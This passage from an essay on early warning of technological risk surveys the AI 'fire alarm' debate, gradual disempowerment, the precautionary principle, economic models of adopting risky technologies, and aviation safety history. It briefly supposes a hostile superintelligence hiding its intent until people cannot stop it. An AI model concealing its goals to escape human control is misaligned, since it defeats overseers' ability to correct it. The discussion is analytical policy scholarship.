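Having time to respond helps only if people use it. In a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), infers that fear of looking foolish holds people back more than doubt about the fire does. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment.

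Yudkowsky argues that there will be no clear warning before *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, because every sign will be open to dispute. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Experts' forecasts of AI also shift with the wording of the question. In one survey, researchers who were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a 50% chance of it within 121 years. Others, who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave the same chance within 44 years.

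In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that embarrassment makes people too slow to act but doubts that they need an alarm. Alarms often fail anyway. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by indifferent actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. Grace thinks concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, spreading discussion and a few people willing to look silly early on. A commenter on the essay replied that there is remarkably little evidence of people coordinating well before a risk strikes, citing COVID-19, *Challenger*, Chernobyl and global warming.

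Events since 2017 fit Grace's account better in one respect, because by 2026 OpenAI could publish a date for a fully autonomous AI researcher without embarrassment, and no single alarm had brought that about. Yudkowsky can answer that he expected such talk to become respectable shortly before the end. The commenter also has a point, since people may agree that something is coming long before they agree on what to do.

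In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that a small disaster will be warning enough. They believe a hostile superintelligence would not act clumsily enough to reveal itself while people could still stop it, so any disaster that people survive would come from a weaker system. AI companies could then explain the disaster away. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, the companies might say they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics.

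Even an obvious failure helps only people who can work out what caused it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced its probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe. They understood every component, so they could fix the design. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI companies cannot trace bad behaviour this way and instead retrain a model until the behaviour becomes rare. If they are right, LeCun's comparison with the turbojet omits the important fact that trial and error made engines safe only because engineers could take a failed one apart.

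Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that shocks make governments wiser. COVID killed millions, and scientists still dispute whether it came from a laboratory, yet research that makes viruses deadlier was continuing with few restrictions in August 2025. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock mostly helps people who have a plan ready, so opponents of superintelligence should prepare one. But the Iraq case should also worry them, because the plan that is ready may be a bad one.

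### Harm can build up without an event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that, unlike those discussed so far, involves no disaster until the very end. Governments have reasons to look after citizens because they need their taxes, work and sometimes military service. Firms need employees. As AI takes over more of this work, each firm or ministry has a sensible reason to hand it one more task, and those that refuse fall behind. People's influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinks step by step, perhaps until they cannot get it back, even if no AI is hostile and no single advance is transformative.

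*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path to a loss of control, in which AI displaces workers until they can no longer afford basic necessities. It finds no single agent or defining event behind the loss. Testing one company's model would therefore reveal little, and managing the risk would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and supports the people it displaces.

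There might be plenty of signs of this danger, such as falling wages or officials who stop answering letters. The second condition fails because people never recognise these signs as parts of one problem. The third condition also becomes harder to meet over time, because the people who would need to act are losing influence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse address a similar difficulty, that an intelligence explosion may creep up in modest steps. They suggest agreeing beforehand on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. A trigger for lost influence is harder to choose because influence has no obvious unit. It is also uncertain whether the process would run its full course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause in that progress, or voters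 who objected while they still had power, could interrupt the process.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

Many laws and treaties contain some version of the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage is threatened, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

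The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), largely accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but considers the strong one incoherent, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, strict testing of new drugs protects patients from harmful ones, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

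In AI policy, for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose slowing an intelligence explosion with compulsory tests, but they also suggest making it start sooner, so that the fastest period would be less extreme. Both proposals are precautions against the same danger, so policymakers cannot choose between them using only the rule "avoid possible harm".

The usual reply is to limit the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms, and Sunstein has defended versions of this. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a stricter version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Under his version, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and would otherwise risk a realistic outcome they could not accept. These limits avoid Sunstein's objection in many cases, because a society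 can survive most losses from caution.

Gardiner's rule is of little use when people see an unacceptable outcome both in building a technology and in holding it back. Somebody may see advanced AI this way if they believe that it could prevent a catastrophic pandemic, or that a more reckless country will build it first. They then have to compare rough probabilities. Many people also care a great deal about what AI could do for medicine, which conflicts with Gardiner's second requirement. The rule works better for a narrow measure, such as a ban on one type of experiment, than for halting a whole technology.

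### When tiny probabilities justify anything

Another objection to Price's principle comes from a problem philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and promises that otherwise, by some unheard-of means, 10²⁰ people will die. If you give this even one chance in 10¹⁵ of being true, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, the stranger can name a larger number. People could use the same trick to block any new technology they fear.

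Price replies that practical decisions must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities they claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer about AI, although other experts reject those estimates, but it doesn't settle how to respond to other strange claims. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) offers a partial test. Before letting an expected loss influence a decision, people should be confident of a minimum for the probability and a maximum for the impact, and should look for other hypotheses with an equal or greater expected loss.

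The stranger's claim fails that test because nothing supports a minimum probability, and it is just as easy to imagine that handing over the wallet will kill 10²⁰ people. The danger from the 1945 atomic test passes more easily, because physicists could examine the mechanism and the possible loss had a limit. But the test favours dangers that people can already describe, since someone who says only that a new technology may have terrible unforeseen effects cannot supply the numbers.

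### Predicting society from the machine alone

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who foresee disaster often infer a technology's effects from its internal properties, ignoring the institutions that receive it and the users who repurpose it. He finds this determinism in much of the theory of existential risk from AI, and in milder predictions too. Scholars once expected the internet to trap everyone in echo chambers and microtargeted advertising to turn people into puppets, but neither prediction has held up well.

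The complaint is serious for higher-order effects, which by definition depend on how people respond. It is weaker against the claim that a system could overpower everyone however they responded, though someone would still have to show that such a system is possible.

Lazar still defends anticipation where progress is rapid, discoveries may reach the public quickly, outcomes vary widely, and people have ways to influence them beforehand. He thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he grants that the second is contentious. He would ask which features of plausible systems make particular harms more likely in today's society, rather than forecast a whole future. Researchers did this with algorithms that help make decisions about people. They showed early on that careless use would discriminate against minorities, and proposed fixes. Lazar partly credits them for the harm being smaller than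 readers of their work might have feared.

That credit is hard to verify, as with any precaution. When a warning succeeds, the harm does not appear and the warning looks like a false alarm. In this case, researchers could at least test the algorithms and measure the bias.

Lazar limits the method to what he calls the technological horizon, the set of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. He thinks transformative AI probably falls within that horizon, because today's leading AI companies will most likely build it from systems like the current ones. He considers the method a bad strategy in general beyond that horizon.

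### Preparing for an effect nobody can describe

The hardest cases are dangers that nobody can foresee. Bostrom's list of ways the world might end includes a category called "something unforeseen". MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise admit that their list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, which may be most of them. It is reasonable to believe such dangers exist, but that belief does not help anyone decide which technology to restrict.

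Their answer is general preparation through better tools for reasoning, more competent officials, and experts in many fields who could recognise a new problem sooner. This can help with the second, third and fourth conditions even when nobody knows what the problem will be. The ozone hole is an encouraging precedent, because British scientists found it in ozone measurements they had been making in Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. A society that funds many curious researchers and good instruments will notice more than one that looks only for the harms it expects.

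General preparation does not help if an effect gives no sign until it is permanent, because skilled officials will be as surprised as everyone else. Their tools and institutions may also depend on the technology that fails.

Even when people cannot foresee a technology's effects, they can ask how fast it spreads, whether anyone can recall it, and how many people a hidden flaw would harm at once. If a product is released in one city first, an unforeseen effect will probably appear there while people elsewhere can still avoid it. Such a trial only protects against flaws that appear before it ends and whose effects stay within the city, so it would not have caught the slow, worldwide damage from CFCs. A longer trial also delays any benefits for everyone outside it, so somebody has to decide how long to wait for a harm that nobody has described.

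## What formal models say about learning while a technology spreads

Economists have worked out how long a society should wait for a harm to appear, but only for harms that somebody can describe. A modeller assumes, rather than forecasts, how likely a harm is, how people would find out about it and how much damage it would do. The modeller then calculates what a *planner*, an imaginary government that wants the best overall result, would do. In some models, the planner adopts a risky technology slowly, while in others it adopts the technology sooner in order to learn. The difference depends mostly on whether people can discover the harm without using the technology.

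### The value of keeping a choice open

This line of research began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Arrow and Fisher considered an irreversible project whose consequences will become clearer later, whether or not it goes ahead. Suppose a dam would bring a benefit of 1 in its first period, and after that is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 8. Building now is worth 1 + (½ × 10) − (½ × 8) = 2, while waiting for the information and building only if it is favorable is worth ½ × 10 = 5.

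A planner who forgot that news was coming would value waiting at only (½ × 10) − (½ × 8) = 1 and would wrongly choose to build now. The difference between this value and the 5 that waiting is worth with news is the *quasi-option value*, which an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is something to learn during the delay.

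An irreversible project can still be worth building at once. If the dam brought 5 in its first period, building at once would be worth 6 and waiting would still be worth only 5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original article's point that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which a planner then weighs against the costs as usual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

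"Waiting" here means delaying the project itself. Hanson advised delaying work on controls while the technology goes ahead, so quasi-option value does not directly support that advice.

Arrow and Fisher's result depends on information arriving whether or not development goes ahead. Critics in the 1980s pointed out that people sometimes learn only by going ahead, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted this. An oil company finds out whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells, so the prospect of learning is a reason to drill a few. But Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions were different, because a biologist can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Economists have since had the same argument about AI.

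### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea of option value to a technology that could spread through the whole economy, with generative AI as their main example. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology has disastrous uses, in which case the disaster arrives at a random time, at a rate of λ per year. Every sector using the new technology at that time suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back to the old one. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it was clear that students were learning less.

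Until a disaster strikes, each quiet year is mild evidence that none is coming. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the rate at which the planner's worry falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous (μ = 0.20), and such a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05). Of 1,000 such technologies, 200 would be disastrous, and about 126 of those would have caused a disaster within 20 years. That leaves 74 disastrous technologies among the 874 that have caused no disaster, so μ falls to about 0.084. After 40 years without a disaster, it is about 0.033.

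The planner uses this falling probability to decide when each sector should switch. Let *O* and *N* be the yearly output that a sector would get from the old and new technologies, *g* and *G* their growth rates, and ρ the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future. A sector that is using the new technology when disaster strikes has a chance η of being unable to leave it, and would then suffer yearly damage of *k* times *N*. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well and its damage would be at least as large as its output, a sector should adopt it when

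*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*) + (*k* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *G*)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by what a stuck sector loses. That loss is everything the old technology would have produced from then on, plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing a yearly amount by (ρ − *g*) or (ρ − *G*) gives the present value of a stream that grows forever.

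Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with two technologies that start out equally productive. The old one grows 2% a year and the new one 2.6%, the discount rate is 4%, and the chance of getting stuck is 50%. In a sector where the damage would be three times output, switching after 20 quiet years would gain 13% of the old technology's yearly output, but the expected loss is 44%, so the sector should wait. After 40 quiet years, the gain is 27% and the expected loss is 19%, so it should switch.

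Sectors with less to lose should switch earlier, so the best path is gradual. If damages range from one to five times output, then under the formula about 3% of sectors use the new technology after 20 years and 78% after 40. Adoption speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Surprisingly, faster growth of the new technology calls for slower adoption in the model. If the technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40, and only 30% of sectors should have switched by year 40. This is because damage is assumed to grow with the technology's capability. Discounted at 4% a year, excess damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, if it grows at 2.6%, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth also reduces the loss from a short delay, because more of the technology's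 benefits lie in the distant future.

This result is fragile. Much of its size comes from a growth rate very close to the discount rate, which gives distant damage a lot of weight. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) also shows that if the damage is a fixed amount that does not grow with capability, faster growth should speed up adoption. In their main model, faster growth should also speed up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. So the argument for slowing down a fast-improving technology applies to dangers that get worse as it gets more capable, such as cyberattacks. Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the feared harms of AI are of this kind, which seems right, though few people would include AI's effect on homework among them.

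Unregulated firms would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order. If a social media company could profit from AI-written disinformation that was disastrous for democracy, it would be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the expected damage to others, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The right tax eventually fades to zero only if λ is greater than *G*, meaning that people would discover a disaster faster than the technology improves. Otherwise, the possible damage grows faster than the planner's confidence.

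The model's weak point is its assumptions about how the planner learns whether the technology is safe. The timing of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so the planner could learn that it was safe without anyone using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology has spread widely. The model also treats 20 years without a disaster from an early version as evidence about the safety of a later, more capable one. That is reasonable for a technology that does the same thing slightly better each year, but doubtful for AI, because a system that can do something new may be dangerous in a new way.

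### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that a regulator may have to let people use AI to find out what harm it does. The model has two periods. Universal use of the technology brings a benefit *b* in each period, and if the technology is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance of noticing a real harm during the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology.

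If people can stop using the technology once they learn that it is harmful, the value of adopting it everywhere at once is

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*

where δ is the weight that the planner gives to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the second-period benefit, which people enjoy only if the technology proves harmless, because otherwise they give it up.

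Suppose that *b* = 1, *d* = 10, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.15. The expected harm in the first period is 1.5, which exceeds the benefit of 1, so a planner who considered only that period would refuse. But the second period adds 0.9 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.765, which brings the total to about +0.27. Full adoption is worthwhile despite the expected first-period loss because it shows the planner whether the technology is harmful before the second-period decision.

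Setting the value of full adoption to zero gives the highest chance of harm at which it breaks even:

μ = (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*) = 1.9/10.9 ≈ 0.174

Without learning, the planner would refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeded *b*/*d*, or 10%. The prospect of learning raises that limit to about 17%. The January 2024 manuscript prints the formula for the limit with learning with a minus sign in the denominator, which would make the limit 21%. The minus sign must be a slip, because the manuscript's own expression for the value of full adoption gives −0.28 at a 20% chance of harm.

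If nobody can stop using the technology, the best choice changes to not adopting it at all. By adopting it, the planner would expect to lose 0.5 in both the first and second periods, a total loss of 0.95 after discounting. When the danger is a little smaller, the prospect of learning can still justify a partial trial. If the chance of harm is 11%, using the technology in about 44% of the economy is worth roughly +0.09, although the planner still expects a loss in the first period.

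Gans finds that the prospect of learning from irreversible use makes optimists more careful and can make pessimists bolder. When use is reversible, the prospect of learning favours faster adoption whatever the planner believed beforehand. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, which published the work, this reverses the precautionary argument.

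But "reversible" in this model means only that people can stop using the technology, not that they can repair the damage already done. To extend the model beyond Gans's paper, suppose the harm, if it is real, also destroys something worth 10 in the second period that people would have enjoyed without the technology, such as a fishery. The expected value of that loss is 0.9 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.35, so full adoption is now worth 0.265 − 1.35, or about −1.09, even though people still notice the harm and stop. Any such loss greater than about 2, or two periods' worth of the technology's benefits, cancels the case for adopting in order to learn.

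### How good a test has to be

Learning before use, which Gans calls "lab learning", can do as well as learning from use even if the tests are fairly poor. Suppose nobody uses the technology in the first period, while researchers run tests that would catch a real harm 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, everyone adopts it in the second period. With the same numbers as before, this plan is worth about +0.52, almost twice as much as adopting at once. If delay is the only drawback of testing, the tests need to catch only about 59% of harms for the plan to match immediate full adoption.

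Much therefore depends on how well laboratory tests predict effects elsewhere. Gans thinks they do this well when the conditions are similar, as with drugs and building codes. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, generative AI may discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but later it may also give them personal tutoring. A test can identify the direct effect but not what happens after teachers and students have adjusted.

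This is a problem for higher-order effects, which arise from such adjustments. Tests may well catch fewer than 59% of these harms, which would favour learning from use. But a technology is also harder to withdraw once schools and firms have reorganised around it, which favours caution. Gans's model can represent both problems, but it does not show how severe either is for a particular technology.

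How much use is needed before a harm shows also matters, as Fisher and Hanemann pointed out long before Gans. Gans assumes that a trial in 10% of the economy has only a 10% chance of revealing a real harm. If such a trial were certain to reveal it, the trial would be worth about +0.72 in the example with a 15% chance of harm, far better than adopting everywhere. Even if the tenth of the economy that tried the technology could never give it up, the trial would be worth about +0.59. So the earlier conclusion that irreversible use should not begin at all depends on small trials being unlikely to reveal harm.

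*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. That advice fits this variation better than the original model with reversible use, where the best choice is always to adopt everywhere or nowhere. It is sensible for harms that show up locally, but a trial in one city would not show what happens when every employer in a country screens job applicants with the same software, so that someone rejected by one firm is rejected by all of them.

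Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether developers may release an AI system at once or must try it out under supervision, and then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, developers disagree about how risky their systems are, and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. They find that the two-stage policy achieves the best possible outcome, whereas a tax on expected harm does not. The two-stage policy also improves on a simple choice between releasing and banning, but its value, like that of Gans's advice, depends on the quality of the trial.

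Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, studies a related problem, in which two designs compete and only use can show whether either is harmful. He finds that a planner may prefer to put more research into the leading design, even though splitting research between the two would keep a substitute ready if the leader turned out badly. If the leading design improves enough, its benefits will outweigh even a real harm. This result holds in the main version of the model because the harm does not grow as the design improves. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm does grow with improvement, which seems the safer assumption for AI.

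Gans also finds that making developers pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting a technology beforehand, because it gives them a reason to consider possible harms from the start. This incentive is weaker when the damage exceeds everything a company owns or appears after the company has closed.

### When the harm arrives late

In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's, the absence of bad news is evidence that the technology is safe. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model a delay between setting off a catastrophe and seeing it. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack sets off the catastrophe but the skater falls in only when the ice breaks later. In their model nobody notices the crack, so a skater who is still upright may be safe or may already have set off the catastrophe.

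Society faces this problem whenever it pushes something, such as the amount of carbon in the air, beyond any level tried before. There may be a threshold, at an unknown level, beyond which a catastrophe will follow after a random delay. Liski and Salanié define the *legacy of the past* as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet arrived. Once society stops going further, the legacy falls exactly as μ does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But each new step adds to it, and the absence of a catastrophe from earlier steps is not evidence about whether a new step will trigger one.

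An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of the spread matters. Suppose a technology's spread carried a 20% total chance of triggering a catastrophe, a triggered catastrophe takes 20 years on average to arrive, and none has arrived yet. If all the spreading happened 20 years ago, the chance that a catastrophe is already on its way is now 8.4%. If the technology spread steadily over those 20 years, the chance is 13.6%, and it rose throughout that time even though no catastrophe arrived. If all the spreading happened last year, the chance is 19.2%. An observer who assumed that harm appears at once would put the chance at zero in all three cases.

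Uncertainty about the delay weakens the reassurance further. If the average delay is 40 years instead of 20, the first of those figures rises from 8.4% to 13.2%. Like both models, these calculations also assume that the harm is equally likely to appear in any year after it is triggered. If a disease takes at least 15 years to develop, the first 15 years without cases are no evidence of safety.

This makes Acemoglu and Lensman's accelerating path look less safe. Their planner adopts the technology slowly for decades, then speeds up because no harm has appeared. If the danger depends on how widely people use the technology, those decades provide little evidence about the untried levels of use reached in the rapid phase. The planner would do better to slow down from time to time and gather evidence before speeding up again.

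Liski and Salanié find that the right response to a large legacy depends on whether cutting back would still reduce the damage. Their simplest example concerns carbon. Suppose each unit burned brings a benefit of 1 but adds to the damage if a climate catastrophe arrives. If a catastrophe is already on its way, with an average delay of 20 years and a discount rate of 4%, each unit of damage has a present value of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.04), or about 0.56. If burning one more unit adds 1.5 to the damage, the present value of that addition is about 0.83, which is less than the benefit. A planner who knew that the catastrophe was coming would therefore keep burning carbon, and a larger legacy makes this more attractive.

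The opposite is true if one more unit adds 10 to the damage. This added damage counts for about 5.6, so a planner who has already gone past the point where further risks are worthwhile should cut back if the legacy exceeds 1/5.6, or 18%. Of the three histories above, only the one in which all the spreading happened last year has a legacy above 18%. In the other two, the planner should stay at the current level. A planner who cuts back should return to the old level after enough years without harm, but not go beyond it. It can therefore be right to restrict a technology for a time and then relax the restriction, even if the harm never appears and nobody's values have changed.

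The fatalism in the first version is logically sound, but it also suits anyone who profits from carrying on. Liski and Salanié suggest that such fatalism may explain Sweden's mild restrictions early in the COVID-19 pandemic, since the country's chief epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained, while Finland and Norway acted as if they could still prevent the worst. This is plausible, but Liski and Salanié have no separate measure of what each government believed.

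Liski and Salanié know of only one other model that adds delays to an unknown threshold, a 2024 working paper by Louise Guillouët and David Martimort. In that model, crossing the threshold makes a catastrophe more likely at any moment, and the best policy again depends on the whole record of past actions. Guillouët and Martimort connect their results to the precautionary principle. In a 2025 model by Tuomas Laiho, Pauli Murto and Julia Salmi, past actions also determine how fast people learn, but their exact timing does not matter. The danger in that model is building too much of something unprofitable, rather than setting off a catastrophe that nobody can see.

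### What the models take for granted

All of these models start with numbers that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman chose a 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters as well. They got their rate of 5% a year by assuming that a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. They say that such values are hugely uncertain and urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. The models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for deciding how many years to wait.

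The models also assume away most of what can go wrong in practice. The planner recognises and acts on a harm as soon as it appears, so the models always meet the second and third conditions for early warning, that somebody recognises the sign and that somebody with power responds. In reality a government may dispute the evidence for years, and the benefit of learning from use then shrinks or disappears, because Gans's argument for early adoption relies on people stopping when they see the harm.

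The model also has only one planner. In practice, a country that delays a technology may worry that its rivals will not. Liski and Salanié report that an earlier version of their work included an example with two countries, in which one country's commitment to stop emitting could lead the other to stop too. This result is encouraging, but the two countries share the risk of a catastrophe, whereas with AI each country might also fear falling behind the other.

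Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in units of output and assume that the planner is neutral about risk, so a small chance of a huge loss counts the same as a certain loss of equal expected size. They note that Charles Jones's (2023) conclusions about extinction depend heavily on how much people dislike risk. In their model and in Gans's, people also survive the harm and go on to make further choices. This assumption suits a failure in schools or banking but not the dangers that worry Bostrom and Ord.

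The most serious limitation is that this approach covers only harms somebody has already thought of. A planner cannot assign a probability to an unlisted danger, or treat a quiet year as evidence about it, because nobody would know what to look for. A modeller could add an entry for "something else" and give it a probability of 20%, but λ would then be the rate at which people would notice a harm they did not expect, which might be very low. If it is 0.5% a year instead of 5%, 20 quiet years lower the probability from 20% to only 18.4%. Better instruments and more curious researchers would raise that rate. Without them, a society can use a technology for decades without seeing any harm and still learn almost nothing about whether it is safe.

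## Aviation: rules learned from crashes, and effects that crashes did not reveal

People who favour learning from use often cite aviation, as LeCun did with the turbojet. Higgins estimates in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that civil aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 people since powered flight began, and that the recent risk of dying on an American airline is almost zero. Engineers and regulators made flying this safe largely by studying crashes. But they also relied on more precaution than the usual account includes, and crashes taught them little about aviation's higher-order effects.

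### Control before power

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 flights in gliders that he steered by shifting his weight, before a fall killed him in 1896. News of his death prompted Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, to take up the problem of flight. Wilbur estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and concluded that would-be pilots lacked practice, which was hard to get safely.

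Wilbur Wright's letters of 1900, in Smithsonian Education's *The Wrights Write*, describe a plan to master balance before adding an engine. He wrote that if the engine of a controllable machine failed, the result would be "a slow descent & safe landing instead of a disastrous fall". He planned to stay a few feet above soft sand, partly because an injury would end the experiments. The brothers also flew their first glider as a kite, working its controls from the ground with cords.

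The Wright brothers did not think caution was enough. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), Wilbur compared flying to riding a difficult horse. Watching from a fence is safer, but getting on produces more good riders. The brothers learned several things only by flying, including that their gliders produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. So they discarded the tables and measured nearly 50 wing shapes in their own wind tunnel, then made nearly 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902.

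Tests on the ground could also mislead the Wright brothers. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they report that twisting the wings in free flight could turn the machine the opposite way from what kite tests had led them to expect. The wing they meant to raise met more air resistance, slowed down and dropped. A fixed vertical fin made the problem worse, and they eventually solved it with a movable rudder.

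The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* contrasts the Wrights with Samuel Langley, a better-funded rival who put power ahead of control and whose machine crashed into the Potomac River. It adds that the Wrights were lucky because the danger of falling was obvious. The danger of X-rays was less obvious. Early technicians tested their machines with their bare hands, and many later needed amputations.

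In September 1908, Orville Wright was demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army at Fort Myer, Virginia. He fitted longer propellers to gain speed, and the same day he took up Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge as a passenger. About four minutes into the flight, a propeller hit and tore loose a wire that braced the rudder. The aeroplane crashed, and Selfridge became the first person killed in a powered aeroplane. The Wright brothers had spent years testing changes in low flights over sand, but Orville was using the new propellers at 100 feet or more with a passenger.

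Frank Lahm, an officer who saw the crash, examined the wreckage, questioned witnesses and reported the cause five months later. Smithsonian magazine's *The Father of Crash Investigation* (2018) calls Lahm's report the world's first on an aeroplane accident. The Wrights then changed the design so that the propellers could not reach the wires, according to Martin (1993).

### How the guardrails grew

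The United States had no federal regulator for civil flying until the Air Commerce Act of 1926. According to a history by the Federal Aviation Administration, aviation companies asked for the law because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without it. The Act required the government to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents.

At first, investigators kept their findings secret. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation* traces the end of this secrecy to a 1931 crash that killed the famous football coach Knute Rockne. Public pressure forced officials to publish their findings, and they banned that model of plane from passenger service until its maker corrected a design flaw. After another crash killed a senator in 1935, Congress concluded that the investigators were too close to the industry and reluctant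 to blame their own agency's rules, so it created a separate safety board in 1938. Today's National Transportation Safety Board has been fully independent since the 1970s.

Pilots also needed a safe way to report mistakes that had hurt nobody. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told the rest of the industry. In 1975, the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system, which received more than 106,000 reports in 2023.

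Regulators rely on analysis as well as experience. By the 1970s, they wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in 10 million flying hours, according to *How did aviation become so safe, and beyond?* (Stoop, 2017). A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take almost 17 years to fly that many hours. Few types of aircraft ever do, so manufacturers have to show by analysis, before any passenger boards, that dangerous combinations of failures are unlikely enough.

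Learning rules from crashes has had impressive results. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) calculates the worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack on a scheduled passenger flight.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
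| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer over this period. Not all measures of safety show only what people learned from accidents, however. Stoop breaks down the death rate by distance as follows:

deaths per passenger-kilometre = fatal accidents per flying hour × (deaths per fatal accident ÷ passengers per aircraft) ÷ average speed

If jets fly twice as fast as propeller aircraft and have the same number of fatal accidents per hour, the death rate per kilometre halves even if nobody has learned anything. Barnett and Reig Torra's figures avoid most of this problem because they count boardings instead of distance.

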